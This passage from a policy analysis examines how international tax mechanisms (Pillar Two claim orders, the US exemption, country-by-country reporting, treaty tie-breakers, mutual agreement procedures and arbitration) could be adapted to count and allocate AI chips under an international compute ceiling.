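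(300 million − 22.5 million) × (15% − 5%) = 27.75 million euros

C collects the 27.75 million if it has a domestic minimum tax, and otherwise A does. The group pays the same amount either way, so C can't attract the group by not collecting the tax.

The deduction leaves low-tax states with a small advantage. In a state with no corporate tax, 100 euros of equipment shelters 5 euros of profit, which saves the group 75 cents a year. The 40,000 chips in B cost 1.6 billion euros when new, so the saving there could reach 12 million euros a year if B charged no tax. To save that much, the group would have to count the chips in full, and whether it can depends on who owns and leases them.

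### Where leased equipment counts

Equipment normally counts only if it is in the same state as the company that owns or leases it. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy, July 2023* (2023) adds that equipment counts in full if it spends more than half its time there. Otherwise it counts in proportion to the time it spends there. A cluster that spent five months of the year in its owner's state would count there for five-twelfths of its value, and the other seven-twelfths would count nowhere.

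A finance lease passes nearly all the risks and rewards of ownership to the customer, so the customer counts the equipment and the owner counts none of it. Under an operating lease, the customer counts the value of its right to use the equipment for the rest of the lease, and the owner counts the remaining value.

The OECD illustrates this with a machine worth 1.2 million euros, which a customer in state X leases for three years at 100,000 euros a year. The machine's average value in the first year is 1.16 million. The table gives the amounts that count in that year.

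| Owner of the machine | Customer counts (euros) | Owner counts | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrelated company in X | 227,000 | 910,000 | 1,137,000 |
| Unrelated company in another state | 227,000 | 0 | 227,000 |
| Company in X from the customer's group | 0 | 1,160,000 | 1,160,000 |

The chips in B are like the machine whose owner is in another state, because the subsidiary in C owns them and the parent operates them in B. If the same proportions applied, B would count about 7,800 of the 40,000 chips and no state would count the other 32,200.

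Tax authorities can tolerate this because the deduction benefits the group. Equipment that counts nowhere only raises the group's tax, and the group can avoid this by moving ownership to a company in B. A group may even leave out assets that it doesn't want to document, whereas under a compute ceiling it would want to leave out all of them.

Dividing a chip by value also makes little sense if the aim is to find out who uses it. A developer with a one-year lease runs the whole chip during that year, even if the lease is worth only a fifth of the chip's price.

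The rule for short rentals is simpler. *MTT32060*, a page of British tax guidance, explains that the owner counts equipment in full if it regularly leases the equipment to different customers for an average of 30 days or less. The OECD includes renewals when it measures the length of a lease. A compute agreement with a 30-day threshold should do the same. Otherwise, a developer could rent 5,000 chips for a month and renew the contract all year, and the agreement would still treat it as a short rental.

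### The same order for chips

Suppose the parties to a compute agreement haven't agreed on a common link. A and C count the chips on their territory, B counts the chips its companies control, and D counts the chips its companies own. A reports 50,000 chips, C reports 10,000, and B and D report zero, so no state counts the 40,000 chips in B.

States could claim the chips in a set order. B may claim them first because it hosts them, then A because the parent company is there. If both decline, C and D divide them using the tax formula, with chips in place of tangible assets. C has one-seventh of the two states' combined staff and all of the chips located in either state, so it gets 57.1 percent and D gets 42.9 percent.

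| Outcome | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No order of claims | 50,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| B claims the chips | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| B declines and A claims them | 90,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Both decline | 50,000 | 0 | 32,857 | 17,143 | 100,000 |

When both decline, C takes on 22,857 of the missing chips and D takes on 17,143. A drafter should specify that the formula counts chips where they are located, because the tax version adds up the assets of the group's companies in each state, which could make legal title matter again. The wording doesn't change the result here, since D neither hosts nor owns any chips.

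### Why states claim tax but would decline chips

A state that declines a top-up tax loses revenue and gains very little, because another state can collect the money. Low-tax states have responded as the designers hoped. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large gains from the minimum tax, and that Ireland is profiting too. Guernsey's treasury lead said fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax.

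These gains are good evidence that host states will claim the tax when doing so brings them revenue, but weaker evidence that the tax has reduced profit shifting. Andrew Leahey, whom Speck also quotes, argues that policymakers should look at whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profit.

Under a compute ceiling, B would decline to count the 40,000 chips because that would free the same amount of its allowance, and A would then decline for the same reason. C and D would be left with chips that they neither host nor control, so they would be unlikely to sign the agreement. The tax penalty for failing to collect would make things worse by rewarding refusal. If D refused its 17,143 chips, its later share would fall to zero and C would have to take all 40,000.

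A small change to the rule would fix most of this. In tax, the right to collect passes to the next state when the state ahead of it doesn't use it, but chips should pass to the next state only when that state accepts them. B's 40,000 chips would then count toward B's total from the day the group installed them until A formally took them over, if it ever did. B could offer A something in return for taking them, but some state would always be counting the chips.

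The order should also end with a state that has some control over the chips. If a ceiling is meant to limit what each state's companies can develop, the chips should count toward A first, and toward B only if A hasn't joined the agreement. B is a sensible final choice because it can cut off the chips' power. D can't do that, so the staff-and-assets formula suits a ceiling no better than the American formulas do.

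The group also needs an incentive to have its chips counted. Under Pillar Two, it owes roughly the same tax whichever state collects it, but under a compute ceiling it could buy more chips if no state counted the ones it has. The agreement could therefore bar suppliers from selling a group more chips until member states confirm that they have counted every chip it already has.

If a higher count brought benefits instead, the tax order would need little change, because B would want to claim its 40,000 chips and A would willingly claim any that B missed.

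### The exemption for American groups

The United States was not among the 65 countries that had passed or drafted minimum tax laws by August 2025, and it objected most strongly to the undertaxed profits rule. Under that rule, an American group's foreign subsidiary could owe top-up tax on profit that the group earned in the United States. The OECD regarded the rule as a crucial incentive to adopt the minimum tax, while the American government called it an extraterritorial tax.

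In May 2025, Congress responded with a proposed section 899 of the US tax code. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* explains that the section would have put extra US tax on certain payments to people and companies connected with countries that had "unfair foreign taxes", including the undertaxed profits rule. In June, the G7 countries agreed in principle to exempt American groups from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. The Trump administration then encouraged Congress to drop section 899, and Congress passed its tax bill without it.

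Many other members of the Inclusive Framework worried that the exemption would put their own companies at a disadvantage. But after months of negotiation, all 147 members agreed to the side-by-side package, which the OECD (2026) announced on 5 January 2026.

An American group can now elect to treat its top-up tax as zero under both rules, for profit anywhere in the world, in financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, some obligations remain:

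- Domestic minimum taxes still apply to American groups. In the running example, C could still collect its 27.75 million if A were the United States.
- American groups must still apply the full rules for 2024 and 2025, and must keep filing returns.
- A foreign group doesn't qualify just because it has an American holding company in the middle of its structure.

The exemption is open in principle to groups from any state with a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent and a minimum tax of at least 15 percent based on companies' accounts. The state must also tax its groups' foreign income, and there must be no material risk that they pay less than 15 percent on their foreign profits overall. When Mayer Brown wrote, the United States was the only state on the list.

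Pillar Two tests a group's tax rate in each state separately rather than on its overall foreign profit. Suppose a group earns 300 million euros in C, taxed at 5 percent, and another 300 million in D, taxed at 25 percent. Its average rate is 15 percent, so an overall test would show no shortfall, but Pillar Two charges a top-up tax on the profit in C.

The package also protects domestic minimum taxes with an all-or-nothing rule. If C exempted American groups from its domestic tax, the whole tax would lose its qualified status, and other groups could no longer subtract it from the top-up tax they owe elsewhere. The exemption could therefore make C less attractive to every other multinational. Parties to a compute agreement could adopt a similar rule and reject a state's entire count if it leaves out a favoured company.

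### Did the minimum tax survive the exemption?

Mondaq describes the whole project as at risk when the G7 made its deal, so the exemption may have helped to save the minimum tax from American retaliation. But Sarson (2026), in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*, writes that the tax could still have collapsed after the exemption if its main backers had left, if other large economies had demanded exemptions too, or if low-tax states had stopped charging American groups. Generous treatment of tax incentives could also have made the 15 percent rate meaningless. He thinks the system has survived so far, partly because countries without an American-style minimum tax would struggle to pass the tests for exemption.

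Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Expects Requests for US-Like Exemption From Global Tax* (2026) reports that an OECD official expected a "handful" of other countries to apply for a narrower exemption, which protects a group's profit in its home state from the undertaxed profits rule but not its foreign profit. The package also lets groups keep more of certain tax incentives for real spending or production, usually up to a limit based on payroll and tangible assets. A host state could use these incentives to compete for data centres.

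Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes a bargain in which American groups gained protection and other countries secured priority for domestic minimum taxes. That priority is a substantial concession to host states, but it helps only those that have such a tax. If C has none and the group is American, A's income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rules of B and D no longer make up the missing tax. C could again offer the group a tax saving that no other state would cancel out under Pillar Two, though American tax might still recover some of it.

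Under the package, domestic minimum taxes still cover American groups. Alex Cobham of the Tax Justice Network therefore goes too far in RegFollower's *OECD's Pillar 2 retreat hands tax power to the US* when he accuses OECD members of having forfeited their right to tax businesses operating within their own borders. His criticism is fairer for low-taxed profit in other countries. France, for example, can no longer use the undertaxed profits rule to collect a share of the tax on an American group's profit in C.

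The Tax Justice Network estimates that tax abuse by American companies costs France 14 billion dollars a year, Germany 16 billion and the United Kingdom 9 billion. These losses already exist, so treating them as the cost of the exemption would overstate that cost.

The OECD's own forecasts are more positive. Before the exemption, it expected the minimum tax to raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year, according to RegFollower. It also expected the share of the world's profit taxed below 15 percent to fall from 36 percent to about 7 percent, which would remain because of the deduction for payroll and tangible assets.

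In a new assessment from July 2026 that takes the side-by-side package into account, the OECD (2026) estimates that the minimum tax will raise corporate tax revenue worldwide by 3.2 to 5.4 percent a year and reduce profit shifting by 22.6 to 44.6 percent. Both estimates compare the current system with no minimum tax. They suggest that much of the system has survived, but they don't measure how much revenue the exemption costs.

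The OECD found that in 2024, the tax's first year, tax rates rose for the groups the tax covers compared with groups outside it, with no statistically significant fall in investment or employment. Leigh Thomas of Reuters reports on a study of companies' behaviour that year that put the extra revenue below the OECD's earlier forecast. Since American groups were still fully covered in 2024, neither study can settle the argument about the exemption.

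The United States might demand a similar exemption from a compute ceiling, on the grounds that its own law already limits its companies. If A were the United States, B and C could still count the 50,000 chips on their territory. But if C had no law for counting chips, the count of its 10,000 would depend entirely on American law. The other parties should therefore accept an exemption only if that law requires a count of the chips at each foreign site. An average across the group's data centres would not be enough, because room under the limit in one state could hide an excess in another.

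## Collecting and checking the figures

Counting the chips at every foreign site requires a report that all companies fill in the same way. Tax authorities have collected a similar report, called the country-by-country report, since 2016. A multinational group must file one if its yearly revenue is at least 750 million euros.

For each state, the group reports its revenue from outsiders and from its own companies, its profit before tax, the tax it paid and the tax it owed. It also gives its capital, accumulated earnings, number of employees and tangible assets, and lists its companies there with their main activities. The report doesn't include payroll, and it assigns sales to the seller's state. *A 500-billion-dollar decision for the world* (Schultz, 2026) therefore had to estimate payroll and customers' locations from other data.

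The report would also be a poor guide to where the cloud group's chips are. It adds up the tangible assets of the companies resident in each state, so the 40,000 chips in B would normally appear under C, where the leasing subsidiary is resident. The number of chips would be unclear too. A new chip costs the group 40,000 euros and loses a quarter of that each year, so 800 million euros of equipment could be 20,000 new chips or 40,000 two-year-old ones.

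### How tax reports travel

The parent company files the report with its own tax authority within 12 months of the end of the financial year. That authority normally has another three months to send it to the other states where the group operates, if it has exchange agreements with them. If the parent's state doesn't collect the report or repeatedly fails to send it, other states can demand it from the group's local companies.

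The receiving state must keep the report confidential. It may use the figures to decide which companies to audit and to compile statistics, but not to tax a group by formula. If it does, it must give up the claim when the other state objects. OECD peer reviews check that states follow these conditions. A compute agreement would need similar limits, because a list of data centres could help a rival company or a foreign army.

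It would also need faster reports. If the group installed chips in B in January 2026, its tax report for that year might not reach B until the end of March 2028. A developer could have finished a 90-day training run about two years earlier.

States are building a second exchange system, this one for minimum-tax returns, which show how each top-up tax was calculated. The first returns, for 2024, were due on 30 June 2026 for most groups. Barbados and Cyprus joined the exchange agreement on 12 May 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 36 countries and jurisdictions (RegFollower, 2026). A group can file one return centrally, and the tax authority that receives it passes on the relevant parts. But more than 36 countries have drafted or adopted minimum tax laws, so some groups may still have to file separately in several states.

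This selective exchange would suit reports on compute. B could receive the details of sites on its territory, and D could receive the details of its developers' contracts. A central secretariat would hold the full report and check the total.

The European Union also requires large groups, including foreign groups with a sizeable subsidiary or branch in the EU, to publish some of their figures. For most groups, the first public report covers 2025 and is due by the end of 2026. Each report shows separate figures for each EU state and for places on the EU's lists of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, but combines the rest of the world into one total. Companies can postpone publishing commercially sensitive details for up to five years, except details about places on the lists.

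If B and D were EU states and A and C were neither members nor on the lists, the public could see B's and D's figures but only a combined total for A and C. The public report also leaves out tangible assets, so it would contain even less information about chips than the confidential one. A compute agreement could publish each state's total and keep data centre addresses confidential. Outside researchers could then compare the totals with their own estimates.

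### How one unclear field can inflate a total

Companies can follow a reporting form honestly and still produce misleading totals. The best-known example comes from a survey of American multinationals by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which is older than the country-by-country reports. Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, explain the problem with a Dutch company that owns a German one, both in the same American group:

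| | Dutch company | German company |
|---|---:|---:|
| Own profit before tax | $60 | $400 |
| Tax | $15 | $120 |
| Own profit after tax | $45 | $280 |
| Profit after tax in the survey | $325 | $280 |

Under the survey's rules, the Dutch company adds the German company's $280 to its own profit as "equity income", even though no money changed hands. The two companies earned $325 after tax, but the survey total is $605 because it counts the $280 twice. The Dutch company's tax rate appears to be 4.4 percent instead of 25 percent, because only the German company reports the tax on the German profit. In 2016, equity income made up 67 percent of the foreign companies' profit in the survey, and companies in tax havens reported almost 80 percent of it.

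Blouin and Robinson applied their correction step by step to the economist Kimberly Clausing's estimate of the American tax lost to profit shifting in 2012. Using her method and uncorrected profits, they got a loss of 42 percent of corporate tax revenue. Removing equity income from profits cut this to 13 percent, and correcting the tax rates as well cut it to about 6 percent. Re-estimating how strongly profits respond to tax rates reduced the loss to about 4 percent, or 10 billion dollars.

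Clausing (2019) objected that subtracting equity income seems to remove some real profit shifting between foreign countries. Blouin and Robinson replied that equity income is no more likely to come from that kind of shifting than from profit shifted out of the United States.

Altshuler, Boller and Suárez Serrato (2024), in *Turning on the Light*, tested a similar correction on American tax filings. They compared the filings with companies' consolidated accounts, which combine a whole group and so shouldn't count any profit twice. The correction cut foreign earnings in 2016 by 30 percent and brought the two sources much closer together, but it barely changed the estimates of how strongly profits respond to tax rates. So double counting had exaggerated foreign profit but had not created the pattern that suggests profit shifting.

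The country-by-country reports had a related fault in that some profit was counted twice. The original instructions didn't make clear whether a company's profit before tax should include dividends from other companies in its group. Large partnerships, which often pay no tax themselves, also reported their income as "stateless", and partners that had to file reported their shares of it again. Blouin and Robinson cite an estimate by Thomas Horst and Alex Curatolo that 14 to 23 percent of the profit in the American reports was double counted.

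Clausing (2020) considers double counting less serious in these reports. After leaving out stateless income, she finds foreign totals close to those from sources without double counting. Companies also have little reason to exaggerate their profits in tax havens, since they know tax authorities use the reports to look for profit shifting. In 2017, American groups reported 56 percent of their foreign profit in 11 havens, but only 5.6 percent of their foreign employees. Double counting would have to be very large to explain that gap.

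The American reports for 2016 showed a profit of 24.9 billion dollars in Bermuda, while the corrected survey showed a loss of 1.6 billion. Clausing cited this difference as a reason to doubt the corrected survey. Blouin and Robinson answered that Bermudian companies had received nearly 24 billion dollars in dividends from related companies that year, which would leave less than 1 billion of other profit. If they are right, almost all of the profit reported in Bermuda was dividends that companies counted because of one unclear instruction.

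In 2019 the OECD told companies to exclude dividends from other group companies, starting with the 2020 financial year. The published totals don't show individual dividends, so researchers can only adjust the older figures roughly. Schultz reduces American groups' domestic profit by 54 percent for 2016 and 2017, 74 percent for 2018 and 42 percent for 2019, using rates from *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting* (2026). A compute agreement should define its fields before the first count, since later corrections could be just as rough.

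### A model compute report

The table shows a compute report for the cloud group. It assumes that the group rents out all its chips by the hour except the 25,000 in B that two developers in D hold under long contracts. Each row covers chips with the same site, owner, operator and type of contract. The last column converts customers' share of use into a number of chips.

| Site | Chips | State of titleholder | State of operator | State of ultimate parent | Contract | Customers' states |
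|---|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50,000 | A | A | A | Hourly | A 35,000; D 15,000 |
| B1 | 15,000 | C | A | A | Hourly | A 5,000; B 5,000; D 5,000 |
| B1 | 5,000 | C | A | A | Reserved for five years | D 5,000 |
| B2 | 20,000 | C | A | A | Dedicated data centre | D 20,000 |
| C1 | 10,000 | C | A | A | Hourly | C 5,000; D 5,000 |

The parties can use this single report to count compute by location, title, control and use, so they could use one count for a ceiling and another for sharing benefits. The contract field should also record how long the contract lasts, whether the customer has exclusive use and who schedules the work, because a label such as "service" or "lease" would be too easy to change.

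Every chip must appear in exactly one row, and only the operator's report should count toward the total. The owner and the large customers could send their own lists as a check.

"Use" needs a definition too. Suppose the 20,000 chips in the dedicated data centre are idle half the time. D has 50,000 chips if use means reserved time, but only 40,000 if it means time spent running work, in which case the count by use leaves out 10,000 chips. The rules would also have to cover chips that are broken or still in their boxes.

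### What company records can't prove

Company records could supply most of the report, but some fields need more checking than others.

| Field | Company record | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Titleholder | Purchase contracts and accounts | Chip makers' sales records |
| Ultimate parent | Share registers | Official company registers |
| Contract | Signed terms and invoices | The customer's copy |
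| Site and number of chips | List of serial numbers | Inspection and electricity meters |
| Operator | Records of who can schedule work and grant access | Inspection of system logs |
| Customer's state and use | Billing and usage records | Usage meters and large customers' reports |

A tax-style return is good enough for the first three fields, because auditors can check them by comparing documents from different companies. Someone has to visit the site to check the number of chips. The return also needs a separate field for the operator, since public information often doesn't identify it. Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 53 percent of the data-centre projects in their study.

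Electricity meters can help inspectors decide which sites to visit. Suppose a group declared 40,000 chips at a site, and each used 1.4 kilowatts at full power, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Together they would draw 56 megawatts. A reading of 70 megawatts would suggest that the site had 10,000 more chips than the group declared, unless something else was using the electricity. But idle chips draw much less power, so a low reading wouldn't prove that the declared number was right.

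### Cloud providers as record-keepers

Cloud providers already keep many of the records needed for a count by use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments use these providers much as they use banks, which must identify their customers and keep payment records.

At a minimum, a provider knows whom it bills and has basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use this to measure how much compute a large job consumed and tell whether a customer was training a model or running an existing one. But without access to a developer's code and data, providers can't currently check what data the developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Further research on secure hardware might let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

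These records would be enough to apply the 1,000-accelerator threshold suggested earlier only if someone combined them. A developer could rent 900 chips from each of three providers for 30 days, and no provider would see a customer above the threshold. Each large customer would need one identification number that every provider used, and its subsidiaries would have to report under the same number. The rules should also cover companies that run their own chips. Heim and colleagues warn against letting an AI company escape the rules by describing its use as internal.

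The main objection is privacy. Usage records could reveal a developer's plans to competitors, and a government could use them to watch its critics. Heim and colleagues would limit the rules to the few companies that use enough compute to develop or run the most advanced models. They note that European data protection law mainly protects individuals, so it restricts information about companies less. Providers would often keep the records themselves and hand them over only when the law required it. Governments might require advance reports of very large training runs.

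This would protect ordinary customers fairly well but wouldn't remove the risk to developers. A foreign developer may trust its cloud provider without trusting the provider's government. Under an international agreement, the secretariat could receive the customer's identification number, state and total hours. The provider could keep the technical logs until inspectors had a specific reason to ask for them.

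Heim and colleagues used President Biden's 2023 order on AI as their main example. It called for providers to identify foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the export rule of November 2026 again requires data centres to check some customers. Those checks serve American export controls, so providers may not collect the information needed to count every state's use of compute.

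### When a state wants to hide its chips

Companies declare their own figures in tax reports, but tax authorities can demand the underlying accounts and fine companies that lie. Under a compute ceiling, the government with those powers might prefer a low count. It might also own the chips itself, so there may be no company to file a report.

Governments already leave gaps in the data, sometimes only because they consider the missing figures confidential. For 2022, the OECD published country-by-country statistics from 54 states where multinational groups have their headquarters, but Schultz could use the country detail from only 41. Ireland and the United Kingdom gave a domestic figure and a single total for the rest of the world. Richardson and colleagues report that some states deliberately underreport their computing projects, especially supercomputers.

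Confidential exchange would pass on whatever figures the government had approved, so it wouldn't solve this. Chip makers' sales records could reveal that chips were missing from the count, but inspectors would also need the right to enter sites that a government hadn't declared. Governments would probably resist these inspections most strongly at military sites.

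## Resolving double counting

If states count chips by different links, the total can be far too high even when inspectors visit every site. Suppose state A counts the cloud group's accelerators by control and reports 100,000. B and C count by location and report 40,000 and 10,000, while D counts by use and reports 50,000. The four reports add up to 200,000, but the group has only 100,000 accelerators. This can happen even when every company fills in its return correctly, unlike the double counting inside company reports.

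According to the group's own compute report, A alone claims 35,000 of the chips, and two states claim another 30,000. The remaining 35,000 are in B and C but serve customers in D, so A, D and the host state all claim them. Most remedies for double taxation settle a conflict between two states, so these last 35,000 chips are the hardest to deal with.

### Tie-breakers for dual residents

A company can be resident in two states at once, for example if it is incorporated in one and managed from the other. Article 4 of the OECD's model treaty then assigns a single residence for treaty purposes. For individuals, the tests are, in order, where the person has a permanent home, has the closest personal and economic ties, usually lives, and holds nationality. The first test with a clear result decides residence.

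Until 2017, the model used a single test for companies, the place of effective management. Now the two tax authorities try to agree on a residence after considering management, incorporation and other relevant factors. If they can't agree, the company gets only the treaty relief that both authorities allow.

If the cloud group's parent were incorporated in A but managed from D, both states could claim all 100,000 chips by control, and a tie-breaker would remove one claim. The tie-breaker wouldn't settle the conflict between A and B, because B doesn't claim the parent. But a compute agreement could borrow the idea of an ordered list by ranking location, control and use.

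Letting a double count stand until the two states agree might work better for compute than it does for tax. In tax, the company bears most of the cost of the deadlock. Under a compute ceiling, the disputed chips would use up part of each state's allowance, so both governments would have a reason to settle.

### Exemption, credit and a primary count

Article 23 offers two methods for handling profit that both the residence state and the source state can tax. Suppose a company resident in state A earns 100 million euros through a permanent establishment in state B, and the tax rate is 20 percent in B and 25 percent in A. Under the exemption method, A doesn't tax this profit, so the company pays only B's 20 million. Under the credit method, A taxes the profit but subtracts what the company paid in B, so A collects another 5 million. If B's rate were 30 percent, A would collect nothing and normally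 wouldn't refund the difference.

Exemption is easy to apply to chips. If A leaves out the 50,000 chips that B and C count, the total across the four reports falls from 200,000 to 150,000. If D also leaves out every chip that a host state counts, its figure falls to zero and the total falls to 100,000.

A credit has no obvious equivalent. It works because A can add 5 million euros to B's 20 million, but once B has counted a chip in full, A has nothing left to add. (If B counted each chip as 0.8 of a unit and A counted it as a whole one, A could add the missing 0.2. A common unit would make this unnecessary.)

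The credit method does keep the foreign profit in A's records, an advantage compute negotiators should try to preserve. They could agree that only a primary count adds to a state's total and record all other claims as memorandum entries. Governments already record emissions from international flight and shipping fuel as memorandum entries in their greenhouse gas inventories.

The table shows two possible primary counts. One assigns chips to the state where they are located. The other assigns them to the parent company's state, except for the 25,000 that the two large developers in D have reserved, which it assigns to D.

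| State | Original claim | Primary count by location | Memorandum entries | Primary count by control, with large customers separate | Memorandum entries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 25,000 |
| B | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| C | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| D | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Total | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

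Under either rule, the memorandum entries record information that the primary count leaves out. If the ceiling were based on control, for example, B's entry would still show that its government could cut the power to 40,000 chips. The parties would have to agree on the primary count first, but a state might concede more easily if its claim stayed on record.

### Corresponding adjustments

Double taxation can also arise when a tax office corrects a price within a group. In the earlier example, the leasing subsidiary in C reported 300 million euros of profit, and A moved 200 million of it to the parent. A charges 50 million in tax on that amount, although C has already collected 10 million on it. Article 9(2) of the model treaty requires C to make a corresponding adjustment, lowering the subsidiary's taxable profit by the same amount.

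C doesn't have to accept A's figure. EY's *OECD 2025 Update to the OECD Model Tax Convention* (2025) explains that the official guidance previously required C to adjust only as far as it thought A's correction was right in principle and in amount. Under the new guidance, C should adjust whenever it accepts the principle, but only to the level of profit it considers arm's length. If C thinks A should have moved 150 million, it refunds 7.5 million, and both states tax the other 50 million of profit until they reach an agreement.

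The new guidance is less helpful for chips. Two authorities with the same list of serial numbers should rarely disagree about the amount. They are much more likely to disagree about the principle, such as whether a developer's contract gives it control, and the guidance still lets the second state refuse on those grounds.

The rule would also have to work in the opposite direction under a ceiling. In tax, the process starts when A claims more profit, but under a ceiling it would more often start when B tried to remove chips from its count, perhaps because a developer in D runs them. D would then have to consider increasing its own count, and the chips would stay on B's count until D accepted them.

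### The mutual agreement procedure

When two states still tax the same profit, the company can ask for a mutual agreement procedure under Article 25. Each state has a "competent authority" for this, usually a team in its tax office or finance ministry. Mondaq's *Mutual Agreement Procedures (MAP)* describes the stages and time limits:

1. The company presents its case, in most cases within three years of the first notice of the action that led to the disputed tax.
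2. The authority that receives the case considers whether it can remove the double taxation by itself. The target is to decide within four months of receiving a complete request.
3. If it can't, it negotiates with the other state's authority. The OECD's target is an average of 24 months to close a case.
4. If the authorities agree and the company accepts the result, both states carry it out.

The four-month target comes from a manual that the OECD (2026) revised for the first time since 2007. It contains 59 best practices, which the OECD calls aspirational. It recommends that the officials who negotiate be separate from those who carried out the original audit. A compute agreement should adopt this separation, since inspectors who had spent months building a case might find it hard to give up.

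Tax authorities closed a record 2,971 cases in 2025, 17.6 percent more than in 2024, according to Legal 500's *OECD 2025 MAP And APA Statistics Published* (2026). They had 6,114 cases open at the end of the year, 0.8 percent fewer than a year earlier, which implies that companies opened about 2,900 new ones. Transfer pricing cases took 30.3 months on average and other cases 22.6 months.

The OECD (2025) reported that 76 percent of the cases closed in 2024 were fully resolved, and only 4 percent closed without agreement. For transfer pricing cases alone, BDO's *OECD - MAP, APA Statistics for 2024 Revealed* gives a full resolution rate of 75.7 percent, with partial or domestic relief in another 12.5 percent. But companies started 1,265 transfer pricing cases that year, and the authorities closed only 1,119.

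Resolution times also vary widely between states. Bloomberg Government's *OECD’s Tax Dispute Resolution Programs Are a Welcome First Step* names Switzerland, Spain and Denmark as the only states that closed their transfer pricing cases within the 24-month target in 2024. The United States took 39.6 months, up from 28.5 the year before, according to EY's *OECD's 2024 Mutual Agreement Procedure statistics show increase in US cases closed* (2025).

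This is a good record for a procedure in which the authorities only have to try to agree. But the procedure, like the court cases about control, is far too slow for chips. In 30 months, a developer could complete ten consecutive 90-day training runs. The tax record may also overstate how well the method would work for compute. The same two tax authorities often have many cases open with each other, so each can concede one case and expect a concession in another. Only a few cloud groups are large enough to cause serious disputes about compute, so there would be fewer concessions to trade.

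The procedure also relies on the company to complain. A cloud group would probably do so if two states counted the same chips and this stopped it from buying more, but it would have little reason to report chips that neither state had counted. A compute agreement should therefore let any member state, or the secretariat, open a case.

Two states may also disagree about whether a dispute belongs in this procedure. Article 25(6), the only change that the 2025 update made to the text of the model treaty, covers such disagreements. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has a duty to treat foreign service companies no worse than local ones, but a state can't use it to challenge a measure that falls within a tax treaty. Under Article 25(6), a measure falls within the treaty for this purpose only if the treaty's article on discrimination applies to it. EY explains that the two tax authorities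 settle any disagreement about whether a measure falls within the treaty through the mutual agreement procedure, or another procedure they both accept, and not through the World Trade Organization.

A compute agreement would need a similar clause. If B stayed under its ceiling by refusing chips to foreign cloud companies but not to local ones, A could complain of trade discrimination, and B could answer that it was only applying the compute agreement.

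### Arbitration

Since 2008, the OECD's model treaty has let a company require arbitration if the authorities don't settle its case within two years. Independent arbitrators then decide the open questions, and their decision binds both states unless the company rejects it.

In last-best-offer arbitration, each authority proposes one outcome and the arbitrators must choose one of the two unchanged. Suppose A and D disagree about how many of 25,000 chips should count toward D. D proposes 5,000, A proposes 22,000, and the arbitrators think the right answer is about 16,000. They choose A's figure because it is closer. D would have won by proposing 14,000. Both sides therefore have a reason to make moderate proposals, and they may end up close enough to settle without the arbitrators.

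This method is quick and cheap, but the arbitrators normally give no reasons. It would suit a dispute about how many hours a developer used. It would work less well for deciding whether a new kind of contract gives the customer control, because the next developer with such a contract would learn nothing from the result. Some tax treaties instead let arbitrators write a reasoned decision of their own, which would be better for questions of definition.

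About 30 states have accepted mandatory arbitration through the multilateral convention that amends many tax treaties at once. The United States didn't sign that convention but has last-best-offer arbitration in several bilateral treaties, including those with Canada and Germany. An EU directive also has an independent commission give an opinion if the authorities miss their deadline. The authorities must follow the opinion unless they agree on another solution. The European Commission has proposed amendments to that directive, according to Meijburg's *Insights from the Dutch MAP Annual Report 2025*.

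Many developing countries refuse mandatory arbitration. Their objections came up again in New York in August 2026, when negotiators discussed a UN draft protocol on tax disputes. Tax Justice Network's *UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) reports that the African Group opposed mandatory arbitration even as an option. The draft would let either state's authority start arbitration alone, which the group regarded as forcing arbitration on a state that doesn't consent. The Philippines argued that binding arbitration conflicts with constitutional sovereignty and with the final authority of national courts over tax collection.

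Switzerland, France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Japan supported arbitration as an optional last resort because they believed the prospect of it would make authorities settle earlier. Switzerland and Russia suggested a compromise in which states could accept arbitration case by case. This would protect sovereignty, but a state with a weak position could decline, which would remove much of the pressure to settle.

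The sovereignty objection would be stronger for compute than for tax. A government may let outsiders decide whether it must refund 10 million euros, but their decision on its chip count could stop it from building a data centre it considers vital to its defence.

A fixed default could replace some of the arbitrators' work. For example, disputed chips could stay on the host state's count until the states agree. Suppose B counts the 20,000 chips in the dedicated data centre for two years, and the states then decide that the chips belonged on D's count. In tax, B would get its money back with interest. Here, B's allowance could rise by 20,000 chips for the next two years while D's fell by the same amount, leaving the combined ceiling unchanged. However, D would have to honour the deal, and by then it might have filled its allowance with other chips.

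### Mediation and conciliation in the UN draft

Besides arbitration, the UN draft protocol published on 20 July 2026 offers mediation, conciliation and the mutual agreement procedure, which EY describes as the central method. A mediator helps the authorities find their own settlement, while a conciliator usually also suggests terms that they are free to reject. The UN would keep lists of qualified mediators, conciliators and arbitrators.

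Mediation and conciliation are new in international tax, according to the Tax Justice Network. The African Group welcomed them as long as they stay voluntary, and several European countries, Russia and Singapore supported further work on them. For compute, they seem more realistic than arbitration, particularly if a default count applies during talks. The default matters because neither mediation nor conciliation guarantees a result.

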